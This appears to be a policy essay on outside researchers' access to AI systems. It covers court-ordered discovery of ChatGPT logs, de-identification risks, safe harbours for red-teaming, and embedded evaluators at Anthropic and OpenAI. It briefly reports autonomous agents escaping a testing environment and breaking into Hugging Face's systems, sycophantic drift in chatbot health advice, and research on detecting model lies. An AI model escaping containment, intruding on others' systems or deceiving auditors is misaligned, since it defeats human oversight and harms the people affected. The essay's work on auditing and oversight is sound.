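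In October the publishers asked for the whole sample of 20 million conversations, and OpenAI refused. It offered to search the sample for strings of words that matched the articles and hand over the conversations containing them. For the rest, the publishers would get only labels describing the type of conversation. OpenAI cited the publishers' estimates that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were specifically relevant.

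Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled for the publishers on 7 November 2025. In the two-page *Order*, she wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why two safeguards were inadequate: the de-identification of every conversation, and the protective order, which limits who may see evidence in the case and what they may do with it. She also cited a lawsuit in which Anthropic, another AI company, had to hand over a sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered to do so.

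On 3 December, Wang refused to reconsider, reasoning that conversations unrelated to news were also relevant because OpenAI's defence relied partly on how people generally use ChatGPT. This answers OpenAI's main complaint well. OpenAI can't base an argument on the whole sample and expect its opponents to accept OpenAI's labels for nearly all of it.

### OpenAI's privacy objection

OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. Its strongest argument was that de-identified text can still be private. OpenAI said its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was not designed to remove medical details, financial information or confidential source code. The users were not parties to the lawsuit and had no chance to object. OpenAI also complained that the Times had so far withheld its own staff's logs from an AI tool, citing the same kind of private information.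 However, the Times had claimed a reporter's privilege for those logs, which ordinary users cannot claim.

OpenAI relied on an appeal court ruling that a judge should have limited disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls to the relevant ones. Stein rejected the objection on 5 January 2026, finding Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). According to the National Law Review (2026), Stein distinguished ChatGPT's users, who had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, from people whose phones the police had tapped. That distinction is real, but people who confide in a chatbot still do not expect a newspaper's lawyers to read the conversation.

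OpenAI then complied. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing data not directly relevant. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) reports that the two sides were to discuss privacy safeguards for these logs in a confidential settlement conference.

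### Twenty-four matches and the dispute over redaction

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Stein to decide the case without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' text in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012%. If that figure is right, ChatGPT very rarely copies news articles for its users.

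In July the publishers had already asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample (The New York Times, *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions*, 2026). They alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of those the publishers had selected, and redacted the rest so heavily that they were "unusable". The court does not appear to have ruled on these allegations. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the request to end the case was also still undecided on 2 November.

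Heavy redaction could make the count of 24 too low. News articles are full of names, and software that masks names in a conversation may also mask them in an article that ChatGPT has reproduced, so a search for long matching passages could miss the copy. An independent expert could check this without exposing any user by planting known articles in test conversations, running OpenAI's de-identification software on those conversations and counting how many of the articles the search still found.

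### Why researchers cannot do what the publishers did

The publishers obtained the logs through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. They could also question OpenAI's staff under oath. In May 2025 OpenAI told the court that it could not search a large set of logs for specific content without building a custom system. The publishers allege that an OpenAI witness contradicted such claims in April 2026, when the court made the witness testify a second time. A researcher who gets a similar answer from a company under Article 40(4) can only ask the regulator to check it.

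A party needs a legal claim before it can demand evidence through discovery, and the protective order restricts how it can use what it finds. The publishers cannot use the logs for a general study of how ChatGPT answers questions about health. Vetted researchers can investigate without accusing OpenAI of breaking the law, but a regulator must first find their request proportionate. An American judge's view of proportionality in a copyright case does not bind an Irish regulator applying the GDPR.

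The case still gives researchers useful evidence that OpenAI can prepare a large sample of conversations. When Wang ruled in November 2025, the company had spent about two and a half months processing the 20 million conversations, so it could hardly tell a regulator that preparing a much smaller sample was impossible. The case also suggests that a regulator should have someone test the de-identification software before researchers rely on its output.

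Lawsuits can harm privacy by forcing companies to keep conversations that users wanted deleted. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs, including conversations that users had deleted, although OpenAI later regained permission to delete the logs. Article 40(4) does not require companies to keep conversations for researchers. This protects users' privacy, but evidence about an election may be gone before a regulator approves a researcher's application.

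### A study of users in crisis

Suppose a European university wants to study how ChatGPT answers people who mention suicidal thoughts, including how often it suggests a helpline that works in the user's country and whether its replies get worse in long conversations. OpenAI might object that many of these chats involve no web search.

The team first has to find the relevant conversations. If one in 1,000 mentions suicidal thoughts, finding 1,000 of them at random would mean obtaining a million conversations, 999,000 of them irrelevant. OpenAI could instead use software to pick out likely cases. If the software missed 200 of the 1,000, those would make up about one in 5,000 of the remaining conversations, and the team would have to read around 50,000 to find ten. A less intrusive check is to write several hundred invented messages, some of them indirect, and count how many the software recognises,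 though invented messages may be easier to recognise than real ones.

Now take one invented user, a nurse on a small island. After a mistake at work she was suspended, and she tells ChatGPT about it late at night. If the software works as OpenAI described its process in the copyright case, it would treat her conversation roughly like this:

| What she wrote | After de-identification | Remaining risk |
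|---|---|---|
| Her name, her sister's name and a phone number | Removed | Low, unless the software misses a nickname |
| That she works at the island's only clinic | Probably kept | Patients and colleagues could narrow it down to a few people |
| That she was suspended in March, as the local paper reported | Probably kept | A news search could reveal her name |
| Her diagnosis, her debts and her thoughts of suicide | Probably kept | These may not identify her, but could hurt her badly if someone recognises her |

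People have been identified from less information. In 2006 AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters worked out who one of them was from her searches. A chat can contain far more detail than a search query. The conversation would therefore still be personal data, and special-category data because it concerns the ChatGPT user's health. The file also contains information about the sister, who may never have used ChatGPT.

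The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* goes too far in calling both de-identification and the protective order "nonsense" as safeguards. The nurse is in much less danger if two researchers read her conversation on a monitored computer, and face penalties for trying to identify her, than if the file is on the open internet. But if one of the researchers comes from the island, the controls will not stop them from recognising her.

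OpenAI could reduce the risk by replacing the clinic with "health worker", the island with its country and the date of the suspension with the year. Some of these changes would barely affect the study. But if OpenAI removed the country too, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT had suggested a working helpline, and if it removed the suspension, they could not tell whether ChatGPT had responded to the cause of her distress. The publishers did not need such details to search for copied articles, so the researchers have a better reason than the publishers did to read complete conversations, but they need far fewer of them.

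Volunteers could donate their own chat histories instead, but people in the worst situations are the least likely to take part. The team could also send ChatGPT invented messages. This would expose no one's private conversations, but it would not reproduce weeks of a real person's exchanges with ChatGPT.

A regulator could approve the study in two stages. OpenAI would first run the team's instructions over the logs and return only summary statistics, such as the share of replies with a suitable helpline in short and long conversations. The researchers would then read a few hundred conversations in a secure environment to check the software's labels, and publish no direct quotations. If they often disagreed with the labels, they would have a documented reason to ask for more access.

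## Permission to test frontier models: terms of service, safe harbours and embedded evaluators

A researcher who sends ChatGPT invented messages about suicidal thoughts sees no real user's conversation, so the GDPR hardly applies. But the researcher needs an account, which OpenAI can close. The same problem arises with most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because outsiders can usually reach them only through the developer's own service. Contracts therefore restrict most outside testing, and privacy law matters mainly when a test involves real people's data. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few outside assessors work inside the companies, but kept the right to withhold evidence from the public.

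### Rules on automated use and safeguards

A thorough test may take thousands of prompts, some asking for things the model should refuse. Developers' terms restrict both prompting on that scale and trying to get around refusals. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 forbid users from extracting output automatically, getting around rate limits or bypassing safety measures. Anthropic's consumer terms allow automated use only with permission or through its programming interface, a paid service that lets software send prompts directly to a model. Its usage policy of September 2025 also bans bypassing safeguards, without prior authorisation, to obtain harmful output. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI bans getting around safety filters, but Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

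These rules have a good purpose, because a researcher checking whether a model would help with a weapon may send the same prompt as someone who wants that help, and the company cannot see the sender's motives. But the rules leave researchers dependent on the company's judgement. An outsider who relies on Google's exception cannot be sure it applies until Google decides.

The company might also accuse the tester of hacking. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's response to the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, which asked the court to dismiss claims partly on the allegation that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking.

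### What health researchers could not test

Researchers can avoid the restrictions on automated use by testing through the programming interface, but they may then miss what ordinary users see. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether chatbots give different health advice to different people. They invented users who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, and adapted questionnaires on attitudes to vaccination and reproduction into multi-turn conversations.

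Stable answers to factual questions hid a tendency to agree with the user that could emerge later in a conversation, for example with a patient who keeps playing down chest pain. The paper describes obstacles to testing but gives no figures for how often this tendency appeared.

Consumer chatbots may use a person's location, earlier conversations or saved memories, and may have safety filters that the programming interface lacks. If any of these changes the advice, a test through the programming interface would not detect the change. The team could not solve this by using the consumer website, because it did not know which of these signals affected the answers and could not always reset a session. Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection also prevented large-scale testing there.

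The models also changed, without version numbers that researchers could trace. A second team might get a different answer because the first team was wrong or because the company had updated the model. Gorijavolu and colleagues ask companies to disclose which kinds of user information affect health answers, to label model versions and to let researchers test the consumer product under privacy safeguards. Companies could do all this without sharing any patient's conversations.

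### When a test involves personal data

The law that matters depends on what the investigator needs:

| Material | Does data protection law matter? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to invented prompts | Little, unless a reply contains information about a real person | Terms of service and rate limits |
| Conversations donated by volunteers | Yes, for the volunteers and anyone they mention | Consent, bystanders and unrepresentative volunteers |
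| The company's logs of users' conversations | Yes, often including special-category data | Approval by the company, a court or a regulator |
| Records of training and safety tests | Sometimes, if they contain users' words | Confidentiality |
| Model weights | Possibly, if the model can reproduce personal data it learned | Trade secrets and the risk of theft |

The last row is less clear than the others. In December 2024 the EDPB said regulators should not assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. They have to examine how easily someone could extract people's data from it. A company can therefore raise a genuine privacy concern about weights, but not about a test report that contains only totals.

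### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the early-2024 policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Several offered a safe harbour for security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account, but mostly excluded research into whether a model would produce hate speech, misinformation or other banned output. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic research on model safety after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal.

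Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of one of them, Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the proposal, after he investigated whether its image generator copied existing work. The group found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies. Its evidence about researchers' experiences came from informal discussions with people who already did this work, so it cannot show how many others the rules had deterred.

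The group asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws, and would treat their access as authorised under computer-intrusion law. This legal safe harbour resembles the Knight Institute's proposal for social media. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise these researchers' accounts, would restore any it closed by mistake and would offer a transparent appeal.

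Researchers need companies to promise both not to sue them and not to close their accounts, because a promise not to sue would not have stopped Facebook from closing the NYU team's accounts. The second promise is harder to keep, because a company's software must decide within seconds whether to block a dangerous request, whereas a court can examine a researcher's conduct afterwards. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. A company that did not want to delegate approval could instead have independent reviewers hear researchers' appeals.

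To protect privacy, the proposal forbids researchers from intentionally accessing other people's data. Researchers who come across such data must stop, report it and delete all copies. Neither promise could protect a researcher from prosecution. Generating certain images is a crime in some countries, whatever the purpose, so only a government can provide that protection.

### The Copyright Office's refusal and HackerOne's framework

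American researchers also worried about copy-protection law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and researchers asked for one for studies of bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

The Office declined to recommend the exemption in October 2024. It found that the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans and rate limits, came mainly from companies' control over their own services, not from section 1201. This suggests that many ordinary tests do not violate section 1201, but the finding does not bind a court that hears a company's lawsuit. An exemption would not have helped much anyway, because it could not have stopped a company from closing an account. The Office's next round of decisions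 is due in 2027.

HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, published a standard promise in January 2026 called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent. It also agrees to support the researcher if someone else makes a claim over the authorised work. A common text saves researchers from interpreting a different policy for every developer. But adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls.

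### The EU code's protection against retaliation

The EU's AI Act gives researchers no right to apply for access, but a voluntary code offers something similar. The Commission published this code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in July 2025 to help developers comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models.

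Signatories must generally use qualified independent evaluators when they assess a model's serious risks. This does not apply if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they search for evaluators early enough and find none. After release, they must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning where available and a version with the fewest safeguards.

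The code forbids both legal and technical retaliation against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, so it combines the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues had requested. In return, evaluators must:

1. avoid deliberately disrupting the service
2. avoid deliberately using sensitive user data in breach of EU law, and delete any they come across as soon as the law allows
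3. avoid using their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety
4. refrain from using their findings to threaten anyone
5. follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws.

Under its procedure, the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. It can delay for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would make a serious risk materially worse. This is a sensible compromise for a flaw that criminals could exploit, because the company gets time to fix it but cannot suppress the finding indefinitely.

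The promise mainly helps evaluators whom the company has accepted. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, but the code does not specify how many would be adequate. A reporter who tests a model through an ordinary account, without applying to be an evaluator, would have a much weaker claim to protection.

### From approved testers to embedded evaluators

For years, companies have invited outsiders to test unreleased models under strict contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) published extracts from some of these contracts. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications. One extract defined confidential information to include the output of unreleased models and the terms of the contract, so a tester bound by it could not freely tell readers what restrictions it had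 accepted.

Pressure for deeper access increased in 2026 after OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

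Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, wants outsiders to have the same access as employees. It offers this service and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound, because an outsider who sees a model only at release cannot examine how the company used it before then.

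Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and publish their conclusions.

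According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same level of access on 12 September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, confirms that its own access under the programme is not comparable to an employee's.

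### Who chooses, what they see and what the company can withhold

The detailed terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) make it possible to compare these agreements with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
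| Access | Employee-like use of internal tools and systems | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What the company can withhold from publication | Non-public information | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information and some statements by staff |
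| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted material | Refused requests and their effect on its conclusions | How redactions and other limits affected its conclusions |

Each company chose its own assessors. OpenAI must also approve the members of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Such checks are reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but OpenAI could use them to keep out a critic. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs OpenAI's approval for any further access. The two intend to arrange a more complete assessment in early 2027.

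Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, assessors can publish independently, although the company can ask for delays and redactions. According to a restriction quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents an assessor from publishing a careless remark as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's warning out of the report if no document supports it. Apollo can still say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

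Users' data has received less attention than trade secrets. Transluce's terms give it transcripts from training and evaluation runs and do not mention customers' conversations. Training material can still contain users' words, because AI companies train models partly on conversations from people who have agreed or have not opted out. Keeping the work on the company's own computers reduces the risk of a leak, but an assessor who chooses which personal data to search may still become a joint controller with the company under the GDPR. Companies could avoid this in most tests by removing users' conversations first or using invented ones.

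### When the public cannot see the evidence

METR's first reports from Anthropic show how much the terms matter. For an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions.

Anthropic has no veto under the new arrangement, and METR has disagreed with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

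METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

On 27 November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland wrote back to the committee's chair, refusing to supply the full report or the missing information (White, 2026). White said the redacted material is commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster, but conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

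The letter does not mention privacy. Anthropic's reason is serious, since details that speed up every competitor could also make AI development more dangerous. That is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a few committee members or a second group of experts could still read it in confidence. OpenAI has agreed to a similar arrangement for Transluce, whose unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can challenge OpenAI's managers, but it cannot replace an outside reader because the Foundation controls the company.

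### How much access an audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly describe a particular system. The paper recommends the first level, which corresponds to the best practice of early 2026, as the minimum for frontier AI. It recommends that the leading companies soon move to the second, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

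METR's access at Anthropic appears closer to the second level than Transluce's six-week review of selected tests at OpenAI does. But the scale measures how much confidence auditors can have, and readers who cannot see the evidence have less. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit from a larger market for audits.

Goyal and colleagues trained small auditing programs with different amounts of access, data and computing power. For measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries and computing power helped more than seeing inside the model. The models were small and used invented data, but the result makes sense because discrimination appears in the outputs. A team testing a chatbot for bias may therefore gain more from a higher rate limit than from embedding an evaluator at the company.

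To detect lies, the auditing programs benefited from seeing the numbers inside a language model as it produced a reply. The scores below measure how reliably a program ranked a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect:

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |

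Almost all the benefit came from the first internal layer. A company could supply that layer's values for chosen prompts and keep the weights on its own computers, which would address much of its concern about theft. The programs were far less reliable on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with the most data and full access. Goyal and colleagues also found that internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted a false answer during an audit. An auditor who suspects the company of cheating therefore has a better case for internal access than one who wants to measure bias.

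### What a legal right of access would have to settle

All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. Lawmakers could instead create a right of access to frontier models, like the one in Article 40 of the DSA. In the United States, Goyal and colleagues cite Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, among proposals to require audits. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a revised version of the bill alongside Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, but none of these proposals is law.

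According to Transformer, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Companies could then no longer refuse all scrutiny. But a government inspector is different from a researcher who chooses a question and publishes the answer, so Congress would have to add a right for researchers if it wanted an equivalent of Article 40.

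Such a right would need different rules for released and unreleased models. Anyone who followed published conditions could test a released model, without proving a university affiliation. For unreleased models, a regulator would need to check applicants' security and independence. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and creating a body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Accreditation would keep out incompetent or dishonest auditors but could also shut out small groups, as the DSA's requirements for internal data may already be doing.

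Developers object that outsiders could leak trade secrets or steal weights. To address the risk of stolen weights, the regulator could require tests to run on the company's computers. To address the risk of leaked trade secrets, it could examine the disputed material itself, as in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* credit case. It would need to protect that material well, since a file of several developers' secrets would be an attractive target.

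Companies can also object that users never agreed to let researchers read their conversations. A law could meet this objection with staged access, as in the hypothetical study of ChatGPT users in crisis. But companies should not be able to use this objection to withhold the results of their own safety tests when those results identify nobody.

Speed would matter more than it does for social media. The DSA's procedure for internal data takes months, by which time a developer may have replaced the model. A law could require companies to keep a fixed copy of each major version for testing, which would also let a second team check the first team's results. Storing and running old models would cost money, so the duty would need a time limit.

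Researchers would also need a right to publish. The EU code's limit of 30 business days on delaying publication would be a reasonable starting point, with longer delays only when a regulator agrees that publication would create a serious danger. If a company wanted to redact evidence for commercial reasons, the regulator could read the full version and state publicly whether the evidence supports the researchers' conclusions.
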